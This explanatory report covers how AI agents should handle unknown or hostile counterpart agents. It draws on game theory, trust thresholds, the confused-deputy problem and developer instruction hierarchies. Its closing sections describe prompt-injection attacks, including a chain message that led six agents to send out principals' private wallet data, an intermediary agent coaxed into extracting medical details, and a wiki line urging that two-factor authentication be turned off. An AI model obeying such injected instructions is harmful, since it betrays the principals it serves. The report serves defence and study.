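# How an agent should treat unknown and possibly hostile agents

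## The problem of dealing with a stranger's agent

An agent is a person or program that acts on behalf of someone else, called its principal. Lawyers, buyers and ambassadors are agents, and so is a language model that a company has connected to its email and ordering system. Agents often deal with other agents, and sometimes one knows almost nothing about the other, including whom it serves and whether it means harm. How an agent in that position should treat the other's requests, claims and offers is an old question in diplomacy and game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose). Artificial intelligence researchers now work on it too.

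In this report, a counterpart is the other agent in an encounter, one that does not act for the agent's own principal. An unknown principal is one whose identity or instructions the agent cannot establish. A hostile agent is a counterpart that gains by harming the agent or its principal, whether or not anyone told it to. A seller's agent that rudely holds out for a high price is not hostile in this sense, because it is still trying to make a sale, while a thief's agent can be hostile even if it is charming. A hostile agent may also be obeying its principal. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that agents can each be faithful to their own principals and still come into conflict, because the principals want different things.

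### Agents of different owners

Software agents with different principals already trade with each other. In *Project Deal*, an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, employees in the San Francisco office had Claude agents buy and sell for them in a classified marketplace for a week. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the agents of 69 employees closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Agents running on the stronger of two models earned $2.68 more per item as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, and the people with weaker agents did not clearly notice the disadvantage. Because the agents all belonged to colleagues in a closed market, the experiment is better evidence that agents can bargain than that they can handle strangers. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents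 that already negotiate supplier contracts.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, and found that organisations still rarely connect agents to one another on purpose. But the firms do see consumers' agents arriving uninvited as "users" of services built for human customers, so they also encounter strangers' agents without planning to.

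### A message from an unfamiliar agent

Suppose a company's purchasing agent gets a message from an agent it has never dealt with. The sender claims to represent a supplier the company has used for years, offers a discount on the next order, and asks for the company's account details so that it can apply the discount.

The message combines a claim, an offer and a request, which carry different dangers. Believing a false claim does no damage until somebody acts on it, but granting the request could do all the damage at once. The offer may be meant to hurry the purchasing agent from believing the claim to granting the request, or the supplier may just have too much stock.

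The purchasing agent is ignorant of several things here, and it helps to keep them apart.

One problem is knowing who sent the agent. An agent that claims to represent a supplier may come from that supplier, or from a thief who knows the supplier's name. Reid and colleagues note that an organisation on the open internet cannot assume that it knows which principal a counterpart belongs to, or even that the counterpart is an AI agent.

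A sender may also exceed what its principal authorised. Even if the message did come from the supplier's agent, the supplier may have authorised a smaller discount, or none. Reid and colleagues give an example from the buyer's side. A company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000, realises partway through a negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, and closes a deal above the new limit. The seller's agent is dealing with a real company's agent, but still ends up with a purchase the company did not authorise.

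The last unknown is whether the agent does what its principal told it. Even with an honest principal and sensible instructions, an agent can misread the instructions or be persuaded by someone else to depart from them. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,400 simulations, run at the software company Salesforce, in which one or two persuader agents posted arguments to a network of 18 to 42 agents. A single persuader could shift a whole network. Fewer than 0.2% of the agents' messages acknowledged a change of mind, although separate probes showed that the agents' choices had changed, so a counterpart reading only the messages would have had almost no warning.

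These gaps are worth separating mainly because they need different remedies. A credential, meaning evidence of identity or authority that someone other than its bearer vouches for, can establish who sent the agent without revealing its instructions. A signed mandate would help with the instructions. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* report, Anthropic has explored a similar idea, in which users would sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must keep. But a signature can't guarantee that the agent will follow the mandate. In a book-trading experiment that 凤凰网 also describes, Anthropic employees gave their agents ranked lists of the books they wanted, and some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted lower-ranked books so that every agent could get one. It is unclear whether their principals had asked for this.

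The gaps look alike from the outside. Reid and colleagues argue that when nobody vouches for newcomers, an agent can no longer tell a clumsy counterpart from an adversarial one. A wrong price in the supplier's message could be a thief's bait, an unauthorised promise or an arithmetic mistake.

### Four responses and what they cost

The purchasing agent has four broad ways to respond, and can combine them.

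Suspicion means acting as though the counterpart may be hostile, by giving its claims little weight and handing over nothing it could misuse. If the sender is honest, the company loses the discount and perhaps some goodwill, since a longtime supplier may dislike being treated as a possible thief. This loss is easy to overlook because missed deals don't appear in the accounts. With too little suspicion, the company loses nothing on most days but risks having its account emptied.

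Verification means spending time or other resources to find out whether a claim or a piece of work is true or sound. Here the purchasing agent might contact the supplier through an address already on file. Unlike the other responses, verification uses resources even when it goes well. If 99 such messages in 100 are honest, the company makes 100 checks to catch one thief, which may well be worth it for account details but is probably silly for a question about opening hours. The worse error is a check that passes when it should have failed, such as asking the sender to confirm its own identity, because the purchasing agent then hands over the details with more confidence than before.

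Reciprocity means basing one's next move on the counterpart's past behavior. The purchasing agent could place a small order on ordinary terms, see whether the goods arrive, and place a larger one if they do. This fails against a counterpart that never intended a second transaction, and against one that behaves well while little is at stake so that it can cheat later. It can also go wrong between two honest agents. If one mistakes a late delivery for cheating and retaliates, it may start a quarrel that neither principal wanted.

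Exit means ending the interaction instead of answering within it. It limits the loss to whatever the agent has already given away. If the offer was genuine, exit forfeits its full value, and it also ends any chance of learning who the sender was. How much harm this does depends on the alternatives. Leaving does little harm to a company with five other suppliers, but much more to one that needs a particular part by Friday.

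Reid and colleagues recommend that an organisation write down in advance which counterparts its agents may engage with, at what stakes, after how much verification, and when they should withdraw. In open environments, they advise assuming that any counterpart may be adversarial, however cooperative it seems at first. They reason that trust usually rests on knowing an agent directly or having a third party vouch for it, and both are missing with a stranger. That leaves inference from behaviour, which a hostile agent can manipulate. This is a good argument against relying on a friendly manner, but how much trade a company should give up for safety depends on how many strangers are in fact hostile and how much they could take.

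### Why "etiquette"

People rely on etiquette when they don't yet know whom they are dealing with. A visitor to an unfamiliar office knocks on the door without first researching the occupant. An agent likewise needs default conduct that works before it knows anything about the other agent, and that the other agent can predict.

The less obvious need is predictability, as an experiment by Hammond and colleagues illustrates. They trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Either rule works if every driver follows it. When the researchers put the two models on the same simulated road, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Both models had the same aim and neither was hostile,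 but they followed different rules.

If an agent behaves predictably, hostile agents can predict its behavior too, which is a serious objection to some defaults. If a company's purchasing agent accepts any message that mentions a past order number, a thief who learns this only needs to find an order number. But confirming every change of account details through the address on file works almost as well when strangers know about it, and honest suppliers can plan for the delay. A default for dealing with strangers should therefore still protect the principal once everyone knows it.

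Software agents have no settled etiquette of this kind. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, has called for behavioural norms, a "social contract", to govern contact between AI agents. Anthropic, according to the *Financial Times* report, is studying norms for negotiation between models, including how often an agent should go back to its user for instructions and how to keep it sceptical of a counterpart without making it too suspicious. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish account of the same report, describes the company consulting law firms about how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the other side. Lawyers are a sensible model, but bar associations and courts oversee them, and a stranger's agent on the open internet may have no such oversight.

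### Cooperative AI

The research field closest to this problem is cooperative AI, which Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues named and proposed as a distinct programme in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). They distinguish "vertical" coordination, between a principal and the agent that should serve it, from "horizontal" coordination, among several principals whose preferences all count. AI alignment research, which aims to make an AI system want what its principal intends, is mostly vertical. Cooperative AI takes preferences as given and studies how the parties can find and keep arrangements that leave them jointly better off.

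Dafoe and colleagues also argue that pure conflict, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, is rare. There are 144 distinct games in which two players have two moves each, if games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the outcomes. In the overwhelming majority of them, the players have some interest in common. This is not a very strong reason to avoid treating every stranger as an enemy, because a count of possible games is little guide to which encounters actually occur, and a thief deliberately seeks out purchasing agents to steal from.

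Hammond and colleagues distinguished three ways that interactions between agents can fail. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate (miscoordination), agents with different goals can fail to cooperate (conflict), and agents can cooperate when people don't want them to (collusion), as when sellers' agents work together to keep prices high. They define conflict broadly, as any outcome between parties with partly overlapping interests that could have been better for one party without being worse for another. By that standard, an honest supplier's agent and an overcautious purchasing agent that part without a deal are in conflict, even though neither attacked the other.

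### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is game theorists' standard model for this kind of failure. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The purchasing agent might cooperate by paying as agreed, or defect by taking the goods and disputing the bill. The supplier's agent cooperates by delivering what it promised, or defects by taking the money and sending rubbish. The table gives the usual payoffs, with the purchasing agent's number first.

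| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Purchasing agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the two will meet only once. If the counterpart cooperates, the purchasing agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the counterpart defects, the purchasing agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so the purchasing agent doesn't need to guess what the counterpart will do. The counterpart can reason the same way, so both defect even if neither is malicious. Each gets 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

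Repetition can make cooperation the better choice, because a player who defects now may be punished later. Let w be the probability, after each round, that there will be another. Suppose the counterpart cooperates until someone defects against it and then defects for good. An agent that always cooperates with this counterpart can expect 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, or 3/(1 − w). An agent that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w). The two totals are equal when w is one half, and cooperating earns more when w is higher. At w = 0.9, cooperating earns 30 and defecting earns 14. At w = 0.2, cooperating earns 3.75 and defecting earns 5.25, so defecting is again the better choice.

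This calculation depends on three assumptions. The first is that the counterpart responds to what the agent does. Against one that always defects, the best reply is to defect, however long the game lasts. The second is that nobody knows which round is the last. If both players know that the game ends after the tenth round, they have no reason to cooperate in the tenth, hence none in the ninth, and so on back to the first. The third is that each player can recognise the other when they meet again. A thief who returns under a new name every time plays a series of first rounds, so for the thief w is close to zero.

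The model also allows only two moves, cooperating and defecting, so an agent can't check its counterpart before choosing or walk away. The harm from misplaced trust is rather small in the model, because an agent that cooperates with a defector scores one point less than if it had defected too. But a purchasing agent that gives its account details to a thief can lose many times what an honest deal would have earned.

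## How much suspicion to begin with

An agent's opening stance is how it treats a counterpart before it has any evidence about it. The agent can't avoid having one, because even ignoring a stranger's message is a stance. How suspicious the agent should be depends on how likely strangers are to be honest and on what it stands to gain or lose, which can be combined in a short calculation.

### The break-even probability

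Let p be the probability that the counterpart is honest, G the gain from dealing with an honest one, and L the loss from dealing with a hostile one. Declining leaves the principal where it was, so it is worth 0. A single deal is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is more than 0 when

p > L / (G + L).

The prudent figure for L is the agent's exposure, meaning the most it can lose if the counterpart turns out to be hostile.

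Suppose the unknown supplier's agent offers a discount worth 10 to the company, and a thief with the company's account details could take 190. The threshold is 190/200, or 0.95, so the purchasing agent should go ahead only if it is more than 95% sure that the sender is honest. Now suppose the company pays strangers from an account that never holds more than 10. The threshold falls to 10/20, or 0.5, although the agent knows no more about the sender than before.

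A promised gain of 190 would also lower the threshold to 0.5 with the original exposure. But the counterpart chooses what to promise, and a thief can promise any discount, so a suspiciously large one should lower p as well as raise G. The company has much more control over L than over G.

G must also be measured against the next-best alternative. If a supplier the company already knows charges nearly the same price, the stranger's offer might be worth only 1 more, and even with the loss capped at 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. The formula also leaves out the cost of checking and the later business an honest counterpart might bring.

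### How evidence changes the estimate

Suppose 9 in 10 of the strangers who write to the company are honest, and hostile strangers ask for account details eight times as often as honest ones, say 80% of the time rather than 10%. Out of 1,000 strangers, 90 of the 900 honest ones and 80 of the 100 hostile ones would ask. The probability that a stranger who asks is honest is therefore 90 out of 170, or about 0.53.

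The same calculation is quicker in odds. The odds of honesty start at 9 to 1. If the unknown agent asks a question that hostile agents ask eight times as often as honest ones do, the odds fall to 9 to 8. A second, independent sign of the same strength would lower them to 9 to 64, a probability of about 0.12.

Whether the question matters depends on how much is at stake. With 190 at stake, the agent should already have declined at 0.9, but with 10 at stake, dealing is still barely worthwhile at 0.53.

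How far a question should move the estimate depends only on the ratio between how often honest and hostile agents ask it, not on how alarming it sounds. If honest suppliers ask for account details as often as thieves do, the request leaves the estimate at 0.9, though granting it may still be a bad idea. Raising the estimate from 0.9 to 0.95 takes evidence that honest agents produce slightly more than twice as often as hostile ones. After the suspicious question, reaching 0.95 takes evidence that honest agents produce about 17 times as often, and a friendly tone is much weaker evidence than that. The ratios also change over time, because hostile agents will stop asking a question once they learn that it gives them away.

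### How many strangers are honest?

The starting figure of 0.9 was only an assumption. People, at least, tend to underestimate how likely a stranger is to be honest. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, describes a game in which participants could keep $5 or give it to an anonymous partner. If they gave it, the $5 became $20, and the partner could return $10 or keep everything. Participants therefore stood to gain $5 from an honest partner and lose $5 to a dishonest one, which puts the threshold at 0.5. In two studies, participants estimated the chance of getting money back at 45% and 59% on average, but 79% and 90% of partners returned it.

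The participants were also cautious about risk. They wanted a 62% chance of winning in one study and 75% in the other before they would gamble $5 to win $10 in a lottery. By that standard, only 30% of them thought their partners trustworthy enough to justify handing over the money, yet 64% and 56% handed it over in the two studies. Dunning and colleagues think people follow a norm of showing trust, because withholding it would insult the partner. The participants mostly gained from this, but a thief could exploit the same reluctance to offend.

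The experimenters assigned those partners, whereas on the open internet counterparts choose whom to contact. If 100 honest suppliers each write to the company once, and one thief writes 400 times under 400 names, four in five messages are hostile even though almost all the senders are honest. The thief's names are Sybil identities, which look like separate agents but are controlled by one party. The purchasing agent needs to know the share of messages that are honest, and when names are easy to create, that share can fall without any increase in the number of thieves.

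### Why newcomers pay when names are cheap

When names are easy to replace, a cheat can also escape its reputation by taking a new one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how this affects a whole community.

In their model, players meet in random pairs each round and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After each round a fraction α of the players leave for good and the same number of newcomers arrive, so a player lasts 1/α rounds on average. Everyone can look up what any name has done, but players can freely take new names, and nobody can then tell them from real newcomers.

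Cooperation is easy to sustain when names are permanent. Players cooperate with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous round, so a defector who gains 1 now loses 2 in the next round. If names are free, a defector can escape this punishment by returning under a new name. In theory, the players could deter defection by all defecting forever after anyone's first defection, but then one vandal, or one player who hits the wrong key, would end cooperation for everybody.

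Making newcomers "pay their dues" is more robust. When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established player defects. A newcomer that accepts this is treated as established from the next round on.

This is an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by departing from it alone. An established player who cheats another gains 1 but then has to return under a new name. If it meets an established player in the next round, it gets −1 instead of 1. If it meets a newcomer, it gets 1 instead of the 2 it could have got by collecting dues under its old name. The chance of meeting a newcomer is roughly α, and the chance that the cheater is still playing is 1 − α, so the expected penalty is (1 − α)(2 − α). For players who last ten rounds on average, α is 0.1 and the penalty is 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71, which is more than the gain of 1. The community can waive the dues in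 about 40% of rounds and still deter cheating.

The waste arises because a newcomer and an established player get a total of 1 when dues change hands, instead of the 2 they would have got by cooperating. The average payoff per player is 1 − α/(2 − α) per round, which is about 5% below full cooperation when players last ten rounds and 11% below it when they last five. Much of the burden falls on newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

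Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where players make occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than one in which established players take from newcomers. An established name has to be worth more than a new one, or players would have no reason to protect its reputation. Taking from newcomers creates that difference with the least loss, because the established players gain at least part of what the newcomers lose.

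In practice, the dues newcomers face are usually less crude. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who wait for a new buyer's check to clear before they ship, and card traders who expect a trader without a reputation to send cards first. The purchasing agent could likewise ask a new supplier to deliver before being paid, which would also reduce the company's exposure to loss.

But dues only deter a cheat who gains about as much as the dues take away. In the model, defecting gains 1, no more than a round of cooperation does. A thief who can take 190 from one company won't be deterred by a few bad deals under its next name.

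Charging an entry fee for each name would replace the dues with an explicit payment. Newcomers could then expect fair treatment from the start, but the same fee matters less to rich players than to poor ones. Friedman and Resnick imagine wealthy players who care a hundredth as much about money as poor ones do. To outweigh a rich player's gain of 1 from cheating, the fee would have to exceed 100. A poor player who lasts ten rounds can expect to earn only 10 from the whole game, so a fee that high would keep out honest poor players.

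"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" favors identifiers that a player can't replace. An intermediary would issue each person one name per community, using a cryptographic signature that keeps even the intermediary from learning which name belongs to whom. Players would cooperate with the holders of such names and defect against everyone else. This restores almost full cooperation without fees, although a cheat may still get more names by borrowing other people's identities.

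All this relies on a public record that nobody can edit. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2024) instead lets players choose whether to disclose signals about their past actions. Pei proves an "anti-folk theorem" for sufficiently long-lived players, a negative counterpart to the folk theorems, in which patience makes cooperation possible.

### Starting small

Where nobody keeps records, agents have no reputations to protect, so the deterrent has to come from within each relationship. *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* (Ghosh and Ray, 2023) restates and extends a model of this case that Ghosh and Ray first published in 1996. In their model, two strangers meet and choose how much to cooperate. After each round, either can leave and immediately find a new partner who knows nothing about the past.

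Cheating doesn't pay at round t if

δ(V<sub>t+1</sub> − V<sub>0</sub>) ≥ (1 − δ) g(x<sub>t</sub>).

Here δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the player gives to the future. V<sub>t+1</sub> is the value of carrying on with the same partner, V<sub>0</sub> is the value of starting again with a new one, and g(x<sub>t</sub>) is the extra profit from cheating when the level of cooperation is x<sub>t</sub>. If every relationship ran at full cooperation from the first day, carrying on would be worth the same as starting again. The left side would then be zero, and any extra profit from cheating would be enough to make the player cheat. So relationships have to be worse at the start than they are later.

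However, any two partners would rather skip the slow start themselves and leave everyone else to keep up the custom. If every pair reasons like this, the custom disappears and cooperation goes with it. Ghosh and Ray avoid this by adding short-sighted players who always cheat at the first opportunity. Their presence gives each pair its own reason to begin with something small, such as the "testing loan" that some lenders give a new client.

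Oddly, this works only if there are enough cheats. In a simple version, cheating an honest partner gains a player twice as much as a round of cooperation. If more than half of the available partners were patient and honest, a patient player would do better by cheating one stranger after another than by staying with an honest one. In his summary of the 1996 paper, Ray describes the short-sighted players as a barrier to entering new relationships. They make a partner who has passed the test valuable, because the next one might well fail it.

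Watson found in *Starting Small and Commitment* that if partners can set their own stakes and raise them over time, two good ones can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first. A smaller order doesn't lower the threshold by itself, because a trial order with a gain of 1 and a loss of 19 has the same threshold of 0.95 as a full order with a gain of 10 and a loss of 190. But a successful trial can lead to further business. If that business is worth 60 with an honest supplier, the threshold for the trial falls to 19/80, or about 0.24.

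People seem able to learn for themselves to start with small stakes. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson had participants play a prisoner's dilemma twice and let some of them divide the stakes between the two rounds. These players chose smaller stakes for the first round, and they gained more from this than players who were given the same stakes by the experimenters.

The second stake should be larger than the first, but not by too much. Ghosh and Ray's short-sighted cheats take whatever the test offers, so even a tiny test exposes them, but a patient thief passes it and waits for a bigger order. According to Friedman and Resnick, starting small also wastes more value than collecting dues, because nobody receives what the partners give up while they wait. But collecting dues requires a record of who is established, which two strangers' agents may not have.

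### When someone else sets the level of trust

Whoever writes a language model's instructions can tell it whom to trust, so an agent may not get to estimate p for itself. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects an agent that guards sensitive information.

In each run, a "seeker" agent asked for help from a "custodian" agent that held something sensitive, often a password. The 19 scenes took place in a company, on a deep-sea expedition and in a Mars colony. The researchers set the custodian's trust in the seeker to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and ran the scenes with four language models, for a total of 1,488 chains of messages. They counted a run as over-exposure when the custodian revealed more than the task needed. For example, a project manager drawing up a budget needs the total payroll but not each employee's name and salary.

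Over-exposure rose with trust in every model. These are the rates when the agents communicated through AgentScope, the main software framework in the experiment.

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Qwen | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

The rate also depended on the framework. At the lowest trust level, DeepSeek's was 0.12 in AgentScope but 0.38 in AutoGen, so telling a model to be distrustful doesn't guarantee that it will keep a secret.

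Xu and colleagues also report that task success rose with trust, and conclude that getting work done trades off against keeping information safe. Their evidence about task success is weak. The success rates they give for Llama-3-8B (0.05, 0.22 and 0.71) are identical to its over-exposure rates, and they cite the same chart for both. In many scenes the seeker's goal is to get the secret, so a leak and a success are the same event. The experiment is decent evidence that trust increases leaks, but it provides very little evidence about whether trust helps agents do legitimate work.

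Trust here was also just a sentence in the prompt, such as "You trust Jay very much" or "You don't trust Jay at all." The seeker had done nothing during the run to earn it. Some of the leaks look like reasonable decisions. In one scene, a gold warehouse is on fire, and an employee asks the manager for the password to save the gold. GPT always gave the password to the trusted employee and never to the distrusted one, which is roughly what a sensible manager would do.

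Scenes with urgent or unexpected requests produced more over-exposure (0.41) than scenes in which the seeker impersonated someone (0.20). Xu and colleagues suggest that open signs of an attack made the models more cautious. If that's right, the purchasing agent is at more risk from a pleasant supplier with a deadline than from a clumsy impostor. All four models are well behind those of late 2026, so the exact rates are out of date. But companies still describe other agents in their own agents' prompts, and calling one a "trusted partner" without good reason could undo a careful estimate of p.

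### Maximal suspicion or a friendly start

Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any counterpart on the open internet may be adversarial, which is close to maximal suspicion. The table shows what the purchasing agent would gain or lose by dealing with 100 strangers without checking any of them, if each honest one brings in 10. Refusing all of them would bring in 0.

| Honest strangers out of 100 | Each hostile one takes 190 | Each hostile one takes 10 |
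|---|---|---|
| 99 | +800 | +980 |
| 95 | 0 | +900 |
| 90 | −1,000 | +800 |
| 50 | −9,000 | 0 |
| 30 | −13,000 | −400 |

With the large exposure, refusing everyone is better once more than 5 strangers in 100 are hostile. The best argument for suspicion is that this share can rise. If thieves learn that the company's agent deals with anybody, more of them will write to it, and a fall from 99 honest strangers in 100 to 90 turns a profit of 800 into a loss of 1,000.

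Even so, too much suspicion can cost more than too much trust. If 99 strangers in 100 are honest, refusing them all costs the company 800, even with a large amount at risk. An agent that refuses everyone also never learns how many were honest, so if it started out as pessimistic as Dunning and colleagues' participants, it will stay that way.

Suspicion may also drive away honest newcomers rather than deceivers. Friedman and Resnick retell a press report about an online support group for parents of premature babies, with about 400 members. Someone claiming to be a 15-year-old girl had deceived the group for months. Afterwards the members agreed to give a coordinator information to verify that they were parents, and the atmosphere put off some newcomers. Someone who came to deceive the group has more reason to put up with the questions than an honest newcomer, who can easily go elsewhere.

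Starting out friendly is the better choice when the possible loss is no bigger than the gain and most strangers are honest. Both were true in the $5 game, where 79% and 90% of partners returned the money and only 50% had to for trust to be worthwhile. But even 90% honesty would not justify giving the same people the company's account details, which would require 95%.

Each action has its own threshold, so the agent doesn't need a single stance towards the supplier's agent. If it thinks the sender is 90% likely to be honest, it can reply politely, ask for a written quotation, and accept the discount on an order it pays for after delivery. It should still refuse to send the account details.

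## Requests: why a stranger's instruction is not an order

If the company's finance director told the purchasing agent to send the account details to a supplier, the agent could reasonably do so without asking why, because the director speaks for its principal. When the unknown supplier's agent asks for the same details, the purchasing agent learns only that somebody wants them.

### Information and instructions

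An instruction from an agent's principal is in itself a reason to act, but a request from anyone else is only information to weigh when deciding what would serve the principal. Suppose a supplier's agent tells a company's purchasing agent that the company must order by Thursday. The purchasing agent has learned of a possible deadline, and it should decide whether to meet it based on the company's interests. It might order on Wednesday because the company needs the parts, or ignore the deadline because the warehouse is full.

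The difference is clearest when nobody explains a request. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives the example of an airline that tells its customer service model not to discuss the weather. A new employee would assume the airline had a sensible reason, perhaps that it didn't want to seem to be predicting delays, and would follow the rule. The purchasing agent doesn't owe a stranger's agent the same assumption. If the stranger's agent doesn't say why it wants the account details, and the purchasing agent can't think of a reason that would benefit the company, it has no reason to send them.

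A language model receives messages from the people it works for and from strangers as text, often in one long sequence, and has to work out which parts carry authority. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, email or other material that the model was only supposed to read.

### The confused deputy

Programmers met this problem long before language models existed. Norm Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the file that held the computer's billing records, which was in the same system directory. The user had no permission to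 write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

The compiler was a deputy for two parties, and it used the authority it had from one to do what the other asked, so no break-in was needed. Hardy proposed replacing plain file names with "capabilities", tokens that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user who couldn't write to the billing file would then have had no token for that file to give the compiler.

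The purchasing agent is a deputy too. A thief who can't read the company's accounts only needs to persuade the agent to do it. Access controls on the accounts won't prevent this, because the agent has permission to read them.

Hardy's remedy suggests a simple test: an agent should grant a request only if the sender would be entitled to the thing without the agent's help. The test works for opening hours and account details, but it is too strict to use on its own. No supplier is entitled to know how many parts the company will need next month, yet telling one may get the company a better price. The compiler could not judge whether its user should write to the billing file, but a purchasing agent can make such judgements. This ability makes the agent useful, but it also means that a thief can try to influence its judgements.

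### What developers tell their models

Askell and colleagues define principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. At present these are Anthropic, "operators" (mostly businesses that build products on Claude) and users. An AI agent that negotiates for somebody else is not a principal, even if it also runs on Claude. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to treat any instructions in documents, emails and search results as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not carry them out, but it should consider their presence when deciding how to do what the user wants. When one Claude model directs others, it is their principal, but it should treat what they send back as information.

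Claude should be courteous to other agents as long as they are courteous too, but it has no duty to follow their instructions. It may treat them with suspicion once it is clear that they are adversarial or mean harm. When it negotiates, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

Askell and colleagues leave a lot to judgement. They don't list the signs of ill intent, and they tell Claude to go by context with an agent that has shown none. Claude is free to decline requests from the first message, so a thief gains very little from its courtesy alone. If being courteous meant being compliant, waiting for clear signs of ill intent would be dangerous, because a competent thief is polite throughout. An agent could follow this guidance and still be as wary from the start as Reid and colleagues recommend.

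The *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ranks the sources of instructions more formally. Fixed "root" rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and guidelines that context can override. Quoted text, images, the model's own earlier messages and the output of tools (programs the model uses, such as a web browser) rank last and have no authority.

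Text at the bottom of the hierarchy can gain authority if somebody higher up delegates it. A user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the instruction files in the project. OpenAI tells the model to ignore instructions in tool output that are clearly unrelated to the task and to follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk. When the user may have intended an instruction but following it could do serious damage, the model should ask first. It still needs to be careful when the delegation is explicit. In one example, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on the company's internal wiki, where an attacker has added a line about turning off two-factor authentication. The assistant should point out the line and wait for confirmation.

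Messages in OpenAI's scheme come from the system, the developer, the user, the assistant or a tool, so an agent from another company has no role of its own. Its message's authority depends on how the message arrives. If the purchasing agent fetches the supplier's message with an email tool, the message has no authority. If a careless developer pastes the same message into the user's turn without quotation marks, it may seem to come from the user. OpenAI asks the model to infer where such text begins and ends and to treat it as quoted, but concedes that telling injected instructions from the developer's own can be extremely difficult. Anthropic's approach avoids this oddity in principle because it goes by whom the sender acts for, but the model still has to work out who the sender is, often from the same unmarked text.

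OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions of the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026. They mainly covered teenage users, false premises and candor about the model's limits, and the notes mention no change to the ranking. Askell and colleagues also expect to revise their document, and say more detailed guidance on work involving several agents is likely.

Both companies present these rules as aims. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models don't yet fully follow the rules, partly because training can lag behind revisions and can never cover every situation.

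### A platform of over 100 agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform where over 100 agents acted for human principals. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models, and a timer activated each of them every few minutes. They could post in a public forum, send private messages, trade goods and pay each other. By the time of the test, they had been interacting for weeks and had reputations that depended on other agents' votes.

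In one test, the attacker sent a single message to one agent in a group of six. The message described a game in which each player had to fetch private data from its principal's wallet, send it back, choose another agent and pass the instructions on. All six agents did this. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. This used more than 100 model calls, which the victims' principals paid for.

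A single refusal would have broken the chain. If each agent had a 50% chance of refusing, independently of the others, all six would comply in only one of 64 attempts on average. The result therefore suggests that these agents were very compliant, although Microsoft Research reports case studies rather than success rates, so other attempts may have failed. The agents also knew each other, which may have made them more willing to comply than they would have been with strangers.

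In another test, the target agent's principal had entrusted it with a medical schedule, a disability accommodation, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact. The attacker never wrote to the target. It told a third agent that its job was to help the target settle in and to report back. The third agent then wrote its own message to the target, which was warmer and more detailed than the attacker's, included a set of questions, and contained nothing that pointed to the attacker. Over five messages the target disclosed all four pieces of information, and the third agent passed them on.

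Here the third agent was the confused deputy, and the attacker exploited its good standing. The target needed to ask how its principal would benefit from a helpful colleague knowing the name of a pharmacy. The answer is the same whether or not an attacker is behind the request. Doubting the third agent's sincerity would not have protected the target, because as far as anyone could tell, the agent really was trying to help.

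Microsoft Research recommends that agents demand a reason before they act. This is a weak safeguard by itself, because both attacks came with a reason, the game in one and the helper's job in the other. A stronger recommendation is to train models to treat other agents' messages as untrusted input and to refuse instructions that conflict with their principal's intent.

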